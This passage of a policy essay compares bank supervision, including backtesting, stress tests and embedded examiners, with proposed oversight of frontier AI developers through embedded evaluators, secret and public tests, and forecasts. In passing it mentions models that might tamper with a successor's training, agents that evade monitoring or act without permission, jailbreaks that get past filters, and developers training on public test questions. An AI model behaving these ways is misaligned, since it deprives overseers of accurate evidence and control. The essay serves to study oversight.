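The higher multiplier is also a weak deterrent by itself. Suppose an honest bank reports a ten-day value at risk of $100 million, so with a multiplier of 3 it needs $300 million of capital. If its daily results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a model that covers only 95 per cent of days would report about $71 million. A bank using that model would probably land in the red zone, but even with a multiplier of 4 it would need only $283 million. The supervisor's power to make the bank repair or abandon the model therefore matters more than the extra capital.

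The committee has since replaced the 1996 rules. Capital requirements now depend on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, which partly reflects how bad those days are. The rules still require backtesting, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* applies it to individual trading desks as well, so the whole bank's results are less likely to hide a desk's understated risks.

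### How banks bent their models

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. A small team in London held positions so large that other traders called one of its members the "London Whale". In January the team's unit exceeded its limit on value at risk. The bank then moved the unit to a new model, which cut its reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report. Over the first three months of the year, the team's portfolio roughly tripled to $157 billion.

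JPMorgan's own investigation found that the new model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers when it should have used their average, which made the market look about half as volatile as it was. The bank's model reviewers had noticed some problems and done only limited backtesting, but they approved the model under pressure to finish quickly. SR 11-7 had been in force for nine months. The OCC had received reports of both the broken limit and the new model and did not object.

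JPMorgan had a risk limit, independent reviewers and a supervisor, but none of them stopped the team. The reviewers lacked the influence that SR 11-7 said they needed. The examiners should have been suspicious when measured risk fell suddenly just after a breach, and someone checking an AI developer could look for similar warnings. If a developer changes a safety test shortly after its model fails the old one, an assessor should ask for results from both.

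Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng (2017) compared large banks' reports of value at risk and exceptions from the years around the financial crisis. If banks reported honestly, exceptions should be no more common at banks that are short of capital. An accurate model should produce about 0.6 exceptions a quarter, but when a bank's capital fell by a typical amount, it had roughly one extra exception in the next quarter. Underreporting was worse when the whole financial system was under strain. Turbulent markets can both reduce capital and cause exceptions, so this pattern alone would not prove that banks were deliberately underreporting risk. Turbulence would not explain another finding, though, which was that banks' behaviour changed around the boundary between two Basel zones, where a bank's gain from underreporting jumps.

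Banks sometimes overstate their risks. Christophe Pérignon and colleagues reported in 2008 that the six largest Canadian banks had only two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when accurate models would have produced about 74. These banks had been holding more capital than their risks required, perhaps to avoid trouble with supervisors. But those years were calm, and good results in calm markets were a poor guide to how the models would do in a crisis. In 2008 UBS alone had about 50 exceptions.

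Loans are harder to check than trades because a borrower may take years to default. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied Germany, where banks began using their own credit models for capital in 2007. The banks switched one part of their loan book at a time, so the researchers could compare loans under the new rules with loans that the same banks still held under the old ones. They found that:

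- the models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point lower than the actual rates
- loans made under the new rules defaulted more often, even though the banks held less capital against them
- banks charged higher interest on those loans.

The interest rates are the strongest evidence, because they suggest that the banks' loan officers knew these borrowers were riskier, while the models the banks showed to the supervisor made them look safer. The financial crisis, which began soon after the change, cannot explain the difference between the two groups of loans, because it pushed up defaults everywhere. Behn and colleagues also found that banks with more to gain from underreporting did more of it.

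Supervisors also check banks' credit models by comparing them with one another. In 2013 the Basel Committee asked 32 banks to assess the same borrowers. The differences between their models could have moved a bank's capital ratio from 10 per cent to as little as 8 or as much as 12, though most banks stayed within one point of 10 per cent. An AI regulator could similarly ask several evaluators to test the same model and see how far their results differ.

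In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed that a bank's own models could not reduce its measured risk below 72.5 per cent of the figure the standard rules would give. It also withdrew permission to use models for some risks. Supervisors had concluded that checking models was useful but not enough on its own.

### Stress tests

A stress test estimates how a firm or system would fare in a specified severe scenario. Supervisors do not have to know how likely the scenario is, so they can examine dangers that are missing from recent data.

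In the 2009 test of 19 US banks, supervisors assumed a deep recession and falling house prices, then combined the banks' loan data with their own estimates. They projected losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten banks to raise a combined $75 billion in additional capital. The government promised to supply the money if investors would not, which made it easier to publish bad results. Stavros Peristiani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that investors had already guessed which banks would fall short but had not anticipated the size of the shortfalls.

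The adverse scenario in the 2009 US bank stress tests was milder than it looked. It assumed unemployment would average 8.9 per cent that year, and the actual figure was 9.3. The European tests that followed were worse. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, passed in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October.

Since 2020 the Federal Reserve has used its annual stress test to set each large bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12 to 9 per cent in the test's scenario, the bank needs a buffer of at least three percentage points, plus enough for a year of planned dividends, on top of the usual minimum. A small change in the Federal Reserve's models can raise a bank's required capital by billions of dollars.

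### The dispute over publishing the Federal Reserve's models

For years the Federal Reserve described its models in general terms and published examples of the loss rates they produced, but kept the full models secret. Banks complained that their requirements rose and fell for reasons they could not see. In December 2024 several business groups sued, arguing that the secrecy broke the law on how agencies make rules, as Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* recounts.

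On 24 October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress-test models and invite comments on them and on each year's scenarios. It published the models with the proposal. Each year it would publish draft scenarios by mid-October and final ones by mid-February. It would also have to answer comments before making a "material" change to a model. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, that included any change that moved one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points.

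Michael Barr, a governor who had earlier led the Federal Reserve's bank supervision, voted against the plan. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, predicted that banks would buy assets whose risks the models underestimate. If many banks did so, they would hold the same assets, and the test itself would have created a new danger. Banks might also put less effort into their own models and copy the Federal Reserve's, producing a "model monoculture". They would object only to the models that raised their capital requirements. Nobody could make the models secret again if the plan went wrong.

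Barr also worried that the models would become outdated, which has happened before. From 2002 a federal regulator used a published stress test to set capital for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guaranteed much of the American mortgage market. Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen (2015) found that the regulator never updated the test's model of mortgage defaults, and that the test's house-price scenario was too mild. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008. This is strong evidence that a published test can fail, but weaker evidence that publication was the cause, since a regulator can also fail to update a secret model.

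The case for publishing the models is stronger than Barr allows. Banks and outside researchers can't point out mistakes in a model they can't see. Secrecy may also have protected less than it seemed to. Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala reported in 2015 that banks' projected losses in the 2013 and 2014 tests were almost perfectly correlated, so a bank could have predicted much of its next result from its last one.

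The two sides also disagreed about how much capital was at stake. Barr calculated that the new models for loans, trading and operational risks would have raised banks' projected capital ratios in the last two tests by about one percentage point, or $115 billion. The Federal Reserve expected changes to its model of banks' income to offset most of this increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model would rely partly on the banks' own estimates.

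In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 while it considered the comments. Barr (2026) dissented again in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, calling the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted.

The Federal Reserve adopted the plan by six votes to one at the end of September, with Barr opposed (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public will be able to comment every year on the scenarios and on material changes to the models. From 2028, the Federal Reserve will also base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two test results. It expects this plan to cut yearly swings in capital requirements by about half and leave overall capital about the same (financial journalist 鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*). Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official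 quoted in the same article, thinks the test has become so hollow that it should no longer set capital and should instead be used to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

Appel's suggestion would give banks much less reason to game the test. But a bad result would no longer be guaranteed to have consequences, and examiners would have to persuade each bank to act.

### Secret and public tests of AI

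AI evaluators face a similar choice over whether to publish test questions. A developer can train its model on public questions, which is easier and quicker than reshaping a bank. Barr's point about irreversibility also applies, because nobody can withdraw questions once they are on the internet. But secret questions can contain errors that outsiders will never find. OpenAI discovered the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them.

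Before a test, a regulator could publish a preregistered plan without the questions, and a panel of outside experts could check the questions in private. After the test, the regulator could release the questions and write new ones for the next model. This would be expensive, because good questions about dangerous biology or hacking take skilled people a long time to write. Some questions would also be unsafe to publish.

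A regulator can also lock in what it is testing before it reveals the test, as the Comptroller did by asking banks for reports as of dates that had already passed. An AI regulator could take a digital fingerprint of the model's weights before the developer sees any questions. It would still need new questions for the next model, because the developer could prepare that model for the old ones, just as a bank can rearrange its holdings before the next year's test.

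### What an AI developer could forecast

Most AI safety tests produce a score rather than a prediction that can turn out wrong. A regulator could also ask developers for forecasts and record how accurate they were.

**Capability levels.** Before training a model, the developer could predict its scores on a set of tests, including tests of dangerous abilities, and give a range for each score. OpenAI did this in 2023 for GPT-4, predicting its success on some programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The forecast was close for most groups of problems, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest ones. Some abilities appear without warning, so even an honest developer would sometimes be badly wrong. Wrong forecasts would still be useful, because a developer that is repeatedly surprised by its own models has a weaker case for a light review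 of the next one.

**Incident rates.** The developer could predict how many times per million tasks its agents will do something serious without permission, such as deleting a customer's files or getting around a network restriction. The prediction would need a fixed definition of an incident, because otherwise the developer could improve its record by relabelling incidents.

**Safeguard failures.** Anthropic has measured how well its Fable filter blocks one known jailbreak. It could also forecast how many hours skilled outside testers will need to find a new jailbreak, or how many harmful requests will get past the filter in a random sample that an outsider checks. Outside testers can produce these results within weeks, so safeguard failures are probably the best place to start.

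The arithmetic of the Basel backtest shows that a year of such forecasts, made weekly, could miss a developer that understates its risk. Suppose a developer forecasts a weekly upper limit for safeguard failures and expects to exceed it in 5 per cent of weeks. If that is right, it has about a 4 or 5 per cent chance of exceeding the limit six or more times in a year. But a developer that exceeds its limit in 10 per cent of weeks, twice as often as it claimed, would still have a 58 per cent chance of exceeding it fewer than six times. Daily forecasts for several kinds of failure would provide more data, though one new jailbreak might make many of them wrong at once.

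The developer could also avoid exceptions by setting very high limits. Banks have a reason not to do this, because a higher value at risk requires them to hold more capital. An AI regulator would need to discourage high forecasts in a similar way. For example, a developer that predicts many safeguard failures might have to limit the model to vetted customers, while one that predicts few would get a wider release but lose it if the forecast proved wrong. Without such terms, the record of exceptions would mainly show how cautiously each developer forecasts.

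Measuring the outcomes would be harder than scoring the forecasts. A bank's profits and losses appear in its accounts every day, and falsifying them is a crime. A developer may never learn that someone used its model to plan an attack, so a failure that nobody notices would count as a success. AI models also change so quickly that a year of results may cover several different products. The SR 11-7 guidance described a related problem with models that make long-term forecasts and recommended early-warning measures over shorter periods, but not as a substitute for backtesting.

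### Why nobody can backtest a catastrophe

Suppose a developer estimates that its models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and the true figure is 1 in 100. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99.9 per cent likely at the estimated rate and about 90 per cent likely at the true one, so such a decade would hardly help a regulator tell which rate was right. It would take about 300 years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one catastrophe at the higher rate. Combining the records of ten similar developers would cut this to 30 years, but none of them will be running today's models by then. Even if a catastrophe did show that the estimate was wrong, the regulator would find out too late to prevent it.

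The Basel formula for loans is meant to give a bank enough capital to survive all but the worst year in a thousand, but no bank has a thousand years of data. Supervisors instead check the observed default rates of thousands of borrowers and rely on a theory of how defaults cluster to estimate the worst year. The checks on ordinary defaults can all succeed even if the theory is wrong.

AI developers could make the same mistake by assuming that their safeguards fail independently. Suppose a dangerous request has to get past three filters, and each one misses 1 in 100. If the filters fail independently, one request in a million gets through, but the rate rises to one in 100 if every request that gets past one filter gets past the others too. A regulator can measure each filter's failures separately, but it also has to test all three against the same attackers, because the system's predicted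 failure rate depends on how often they fail together.

A stress test is more practical than a backtest for the most serious dangers. A regulator could tell a developer to assume that a thief has copied its model's weights, or that its agents have begun attacking another company's computers, and ask what would happen next. An assessor can check part of the answer with a drill. If the developer says it can detect rogue agents within ten minutes and shut them down within an hour, the assessor can stage an incident without warning the staff and time the response.

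## Examiners inside the firm

An assessor can run an unannounced drill only if they already work inside the company and know which systems to watch. Government examiners have worked inside large American banks for decades, each following a single bank all year. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began admitting outside evaluators under agreements that borrow from this practice.

### A year of supervision at a large bank

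Thomas Eisenbach and colleagues (2015) described the practice at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where they worked, in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Companies*. In 2014 each of the eight largest and most important banking groups had 15 to 20 Federal Reserve staff assigned exclusively to it. Some specialised in a line of business, such as mortgages, and others in a type of risk, such as running short of cash.

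At the start of each year, the team plans which parts of the bank to examine in depth. Its members then spend most of their time reading. The bank sends them the daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports that its own managers use, and they look for changes. They also regularly meet people at the bank, from business specialists to directors, and ask them how they reached particular decisions.

Suppose the reports show that a bank relies more each month on a few large depositors. The team might first ask the bank's treasurer why. If the answer is unconvincing, the team can open an examination, requesting documents, interviewing staff and testing whether the bank's cash forecasts match its records. Sometimes examiners study the same subject at several banks at once, which makes an unusually weak bank easier to spot.

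At the end of the year the team turns its findings into ratings. A large banking group gets one rating each for capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A bad rating can stop the group from buying other companies. If the team finds a problem, it can respond with increasingly strong measures.

| Step | Who knows about it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Matter requiring attention | The bank and its supervisors | The bank must fix the problem within a reasonable time |
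| Matter requiring immediate attention | The bank and its supervisors | The bank must act at once |
| Memorandum of understanding | The bank's directors, who sign it, and its supervisors | A private commitment that courts do not enforce |
| Written agreement or cease-and-desist order | The public | Legally binding, with fines for breaking it |

Most problems never get past the first two steps, but banks take those steps seriously because of the last one. In 2018, for example, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond about $1.95 trillion in assets until it repaired its controls. The bank needed more than seven years to get the limit lifted.

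### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Supervisors spend the most time on banks that worry them, so simply comparing closely supervised banks with others would make supervision look harmful. Economists have therefore needed cases in which a bank got more or less attention for reasons unrelated to those worries.

Each of the 12 regional Federal Reserve banks pays extra attention to the largest banks in its own district, so a mid-sized bank may rank near the top in one district and far down the list in another. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) used this difference to compare similar banks in different districts. Records of examiners' hours confirmed that the top-ranked banks got more attention, even after allowing for their size, complexity and risk. These banks made safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns than similar banks elsewhere,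 and they did not grow more slowly or earn less. The results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence about the firms with the biggest teams of examiners, because the very largest banks have no close match in another district.

John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied an accidental cut in supervision. In 1983 the regulator of American savings banks moved its office for five south-central states from Little Rock to Dallas. About three-quarters of the supervisory staff left instead of moving, and the number of examinations fell by roughly a third over the next two years. Savings banks in those states then grew faster, made riskier loans, relied more on low-quality capital and were much more likely to fail than savings banks elsewhere. Texas had an oil bust in the same decade, which would have caused failures under any supervisor, but the banks took the extra risks before oil prices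 collapsed in 1986. The study is good evidence that examiners had been limiting the risks these banks took.

How strict the examiners are also matters. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, so Sumit Agarwal and colleagues (2014) could compare how the two treated the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. When federal examiners were in charge, banks reported more bad loans and held more capital. Banks failed more often in states where the state examiners were more lenient relative to the federal ones.

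These studies measured supervision by its results, such as bad loans and bank failures. AI has no comparable record of outcomes yet, so nobody can test evaluators at AI companies the same way.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. Much of its money came from technology companies whose deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and it had put a large share into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. In late 2021 examiners issued six findings about how it managed its cash. In 2022 they lowered its management rating and began preparing a memorandum of understanding, but had not finished it when depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023. Customers tried to take out another $100 billion the next morning, and the bank closed.

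Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and, when they did find weaknesses, had not made it fix them quickly enough.

Credit Suisse failed the same month, and the Swiss government arranged for UBS to buy it. Between 2018 and 2022 the Swiss supervisor, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and recorded 382 points that needed action, 113 of them serious. It could order changes but had no power to fine the bank, and it asked for that power afterwards.

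In both cases officials had enough access to see that something was wrong. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners also had strong legal powers, but they used them too slowly. An AI evaluator with excellent access could fail in the same way, so an agreement should set a deadline for the developer to fix each serious problem and a consequence for missing it.

American officials concluded instead that examiners had spent too much time on paperwork. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed that examiners issue formal criticism only when a practice breaks the law or could materially harm a bank's finances. In 2026 regulators set a stricter test for criticism and limited the time examiners spend in banks. Silicon Valley Bank gives the officials' complaint some support, since many of examiners' 31 findings there concerned governance and procedures. But signs of poor management often appear before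 any loss. The bank's finances still looked healthy when examiners criticised its cash planning in 2021, and under a stricter test they might have struggled to justify the criticism.

### The case for supervising AI developers

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise AI companies much as they supervise banks. Officials could block or delay the release of a model, order changes to it, or have it withdrawn.

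Letting supervisors decide what to ask for is useful because a company can learn to pass a fixed test without becoming safer. This is harder when the company doesn't know which logs an examiner will ask for next. A permanent team would also learn how one company works and could react when something changed between releases. And the government would gain experts who could later help write better rules.

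Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also warns that while a developer is using a new model internally, the model might tamper with the training of its successor. Tests of a finished model would miss this danger. It depends on the company's controls as well as on the model, such as whether monitoring software covers every place the model is running, and an outsider who can only send the model questions cannot check those controls.

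A supervisor could start with a developer's incident reports and test results, then try to reproduce a surprising result itself. It would not have to repeat all of the developer's work.

The staffing looks manageable. Teams of 15 to 20 people at five to ten American developers would need 75 to 200 people, and Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff. Deciding what the teams should measure would be harder. Banks report their capital and cash in standard forms, so a supervisor can compare one bank with another. Cotra points out that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. A supervisor could still form a judgement, but it would be hard to tell a strict team from a lenient one. Agarwal and colleagues could tell strict examiners from lenient ones only because both sets used the same rating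 scale.

### The agreements of 2026

Evaluators had little time inside AI companies before the autumn. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early visits. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses that the company had not known about. In the summer, staff from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

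The March visit is good evidence that access helps. One person working for three weeks found faults that Anthropic's own staff had missed, though the company chose which systems that person could attack.

Anthropic widened METR's access on 15 October. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). METR's team has company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues.

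OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. The table compares three of the year's agreements with the position of a Federal Reserve team.

| | Federal Reserve team at a large bank | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A legal right to almost any record | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many transcripts |
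| Staff and time | 15 to 20 people, all year | Six people, under an ongoing commitment | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Publication | Most findings stay secret, but formal orders are public | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact set categories of information | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information | One report; OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay secret |
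| Power to stop anything | Can obtain binding orders | None | None | None, but it can take concerns to a board committee |

Goodfire and METR have narrower tasks at OpenAI. Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and it also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.

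In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, and Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall short of it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports this view, stating that the access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two also intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027.

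Another weakness is that Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it lets the company keep an employee's warning out of the report when no document supports it. A bank examiner who hears such a warning can demand the relevant documents.

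These terms are still better than those of a few weeks earlier. When METR assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, the company could review and edit METR's summary, as METR (2026) disclosed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither. Under the new agreement, Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can redact only narrow categories of information, such as customer data, legal advice and the design of its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

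### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

In its largest assessment of 2026, METR examined how much faster Anthropic is developing AI because it uses AI to do the work. Tests of a finished model could not measure this. The speedup matters for safety because faster development leaves less time to find and fix problems in each model.

METR's staff worked on the Anthropic estimate from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. That comes to roughly half a year of one person's work, which a Federal Reserve team does in less than two weeks.

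Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress.

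METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, rather than at twice the old rate. But in informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure is a poor guide to the company's progress, because an engineer who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a training run.

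The assessment also let METR compare what Anthropic knew with what it had told the public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a private version that METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been a better description.

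The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A reader of the public report could not have known how close the company was to it. This finding is the clearest benefit so far of letting an outsider read internal documents.

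But the public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than the one it announced in October. METR could still state its main conclusions and show where redactions mattered.

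A committee of the British parliament asked for the full report in November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, arguing that reasons against publishing a document do not justify withholding it from a committee that can keep it private (Byrne, 2026).

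Byrne's argument is persuasive. Bank examiners' findings are mostly secret too, but a public agency holds them and can act on them. If a bank fails at a large cost to the insurance fund, an inspector general must publish a review of what the examiners did. No public authority oversees METR, so only its own staff and Anthropic's can read its evidence. Anthropic could give the full report to a government body with secure facilities, such as the AI Security Institute, which would reduce this problem without helping Anthropic's rivals.

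### Evaluators who cannot stop anything

Julie Andersen Hill, a scholar of banking law, objects that evaluators without enforcement power are not supervisors. The distinction matters because a bank responds to an examiner's private criticism knowing that an order might follow, while an AI developer that ignores METR risks only embarrassment. Apollo Research raises a similar concern about its own work in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions.

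The usual reply is that access and publication are a useful first step. Cotra thinks evidence about risk should be public before anyone can properly audit it, because people need to inspect judgements to develop good standards from them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also begin with publication, then move to contracts that give an outsider the power to stop something, and finally to law.

Hill is right about what these evaluators are, but they are still useful. METR's report gave Byrne's committee a specific finding to pursue. A government would be mistaken to treat the agreements as a substitute for supervision, though, because they cover only companies that volunteer, and a company under commercial pressure can let them lapse. Redactions also weaken the case for starting with publication, because other researchers cannot build standards from evidence they are not allowed to see.

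Even without a law, Transluce can do more than write a report. It can take its concerns to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. In 2024, OpenAI gave this committee the power to delay a release, which Transluce does not have. The committee's members are not outsiders, however, because they belong to OpenAI's own foundation.

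A contract could go further by naming the findings that would require a developer to act. For example, if evaluators showed that agents could evade the developer's monitoring, the developer might have to cut those agents off from the internet until the evaluators had tested a fix. The developer would know in advance what would trigger this restriction, and the evaluators would not have to persuade it to act during an emergency.

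Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a named senior employee who must respond to each finding. Serious problems would go to the board and, if the board failed to act, to a government body. This would be much closer to bank supervision, provided that the government body had the legal power to intervene.

### Capture and who pays

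Regulatory capture means that officials come to serve the firms they oversee. This can happen because they hope for a job there, or because they start to see things the way the firm does after working beside its staff for years. In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its examiners had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim found that the examiners deferred too much to banks and were afraid to speak up.

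The evidence is less clear on whether the hope of a job at a bank makes examiners lenient. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign of this among state examiners, whose leniency was better explained by concern for the local economy and a shortage of resources. In another study from 2014, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more regulators moved to banks when enforcement was strict. If banks mainly rewarded leniency, more would probably have moved when enforcement was lax. Banks may instead have wanted people who understood the rules.

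AI evaluators probably face more pressure than bank examiners. Besides having personal ties to developers' staff, they depend on developers for access, and developers can offer them far more money. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that might sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

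Bank regulators usually move a lead examiner to another bank after about five years. An AI evaluator could also move its staff between developers, but they would take one company's secrets to its rival. Alternating between evaluation organisations might work better. If METR and Apollo took turns at the same developer on a fixed schedule and used the same scale, readers could see whether one was consistently more lenient, though some knowledge would be lost at each change.

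**Cooling-off periods.** American law bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the government. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts among its protocols. A cooling-off period also protects trade secrets, because AI is advancing so fast that they lose much of their value within a year. But the field is small, and good researchers may refuse to become evaluators if they must then wait to take their most likely next job. Paying them during the wait would help.

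METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of the company's models. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest, but it leaves evaluators dependent on donors, who may not want to fund permanent teams at every developer.

Accenture's arrangement has the opposite problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, and acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding it. The money could pay for far more staff than METR has. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's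 clients. A harsh report could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

Every developer could pay into a pooled fund, and a board they did not control would appoint the evaluators and set their fees. The board would also need to appoint evaluators for several years. Otherwise a developer could decline to renew the agreement after an unwelcome report, and the evaluator would know this while writing the report.

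## Inspecting the records behind the evidence

False records can fool even an evaluator who is independent and free to publish. Drug regulators learned this from laboratories that invented data. They now send inspectors to compare reported results with the original notes, charts and computer files, and they require companies to keep those records in a form that is hard to alter secretly.

### From a reported result back to the patient

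Before the FDA inspects a hospital that took part in a trial, it gets a list of the results the company reported for each patient there. The inspector then compares the list with the patients' medical files. For example, if the company reported a blood pressure of 142 on 3 March, the inspector looks for a clinic note from that day with the same number. Inspectors also check that the patients existed, agreed to take part and met the trial's entry rules.

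In 2002, inspectors visited Anne Kirkman Campbell, an Alabama doctor who had enrolled more than 400 people in a trial of the antibiotic Ketek, more than any other doctor in the study. They found evidence that she had fabricated data, and she later went to prison for fraud.

Laboratories and factories keep many original records on computers. FDA rules from 1997 require an audit trail, an automatic log of who created or changed each entry and when. In 2013 an inspector at a Fresenius Kabi factory in Kalyani, India, found that staff had run unofficial tests before the official ones and left failing results out of the record.

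An inspector can check a random sample of entries instead of reading them all. If a laboratory has falsified 5 per cent of its entries, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry (1 − 0.95^60). If it has falsified 1 in 1,000, the chance is only about 6 per cent. A sample also cannot reveal tests that the laboratory left out of its files. To find those, inspectors compare separate sets of records, such as the samples a laboratory received and the tests it reported.

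FDA reviewers also receive the data for individual patients and can redo the company's analysis. In 2000 a journal article reported that the painkiller celecoxib caused fewer ulcers than older drugs, but it used only the first six months of data from trials that had run longer. FDA reviewers had the full data, which showed no clear advantage in serious ulcer complications.

Inspecting the records can also clear a company. In 2010 an FDA reviewer argued that the people running a trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone had judged doubtful cases in the drug's favour. A team at Duke University then re-examined the records and got much the same result as the original trial.

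### Three frauds and the rules that followed

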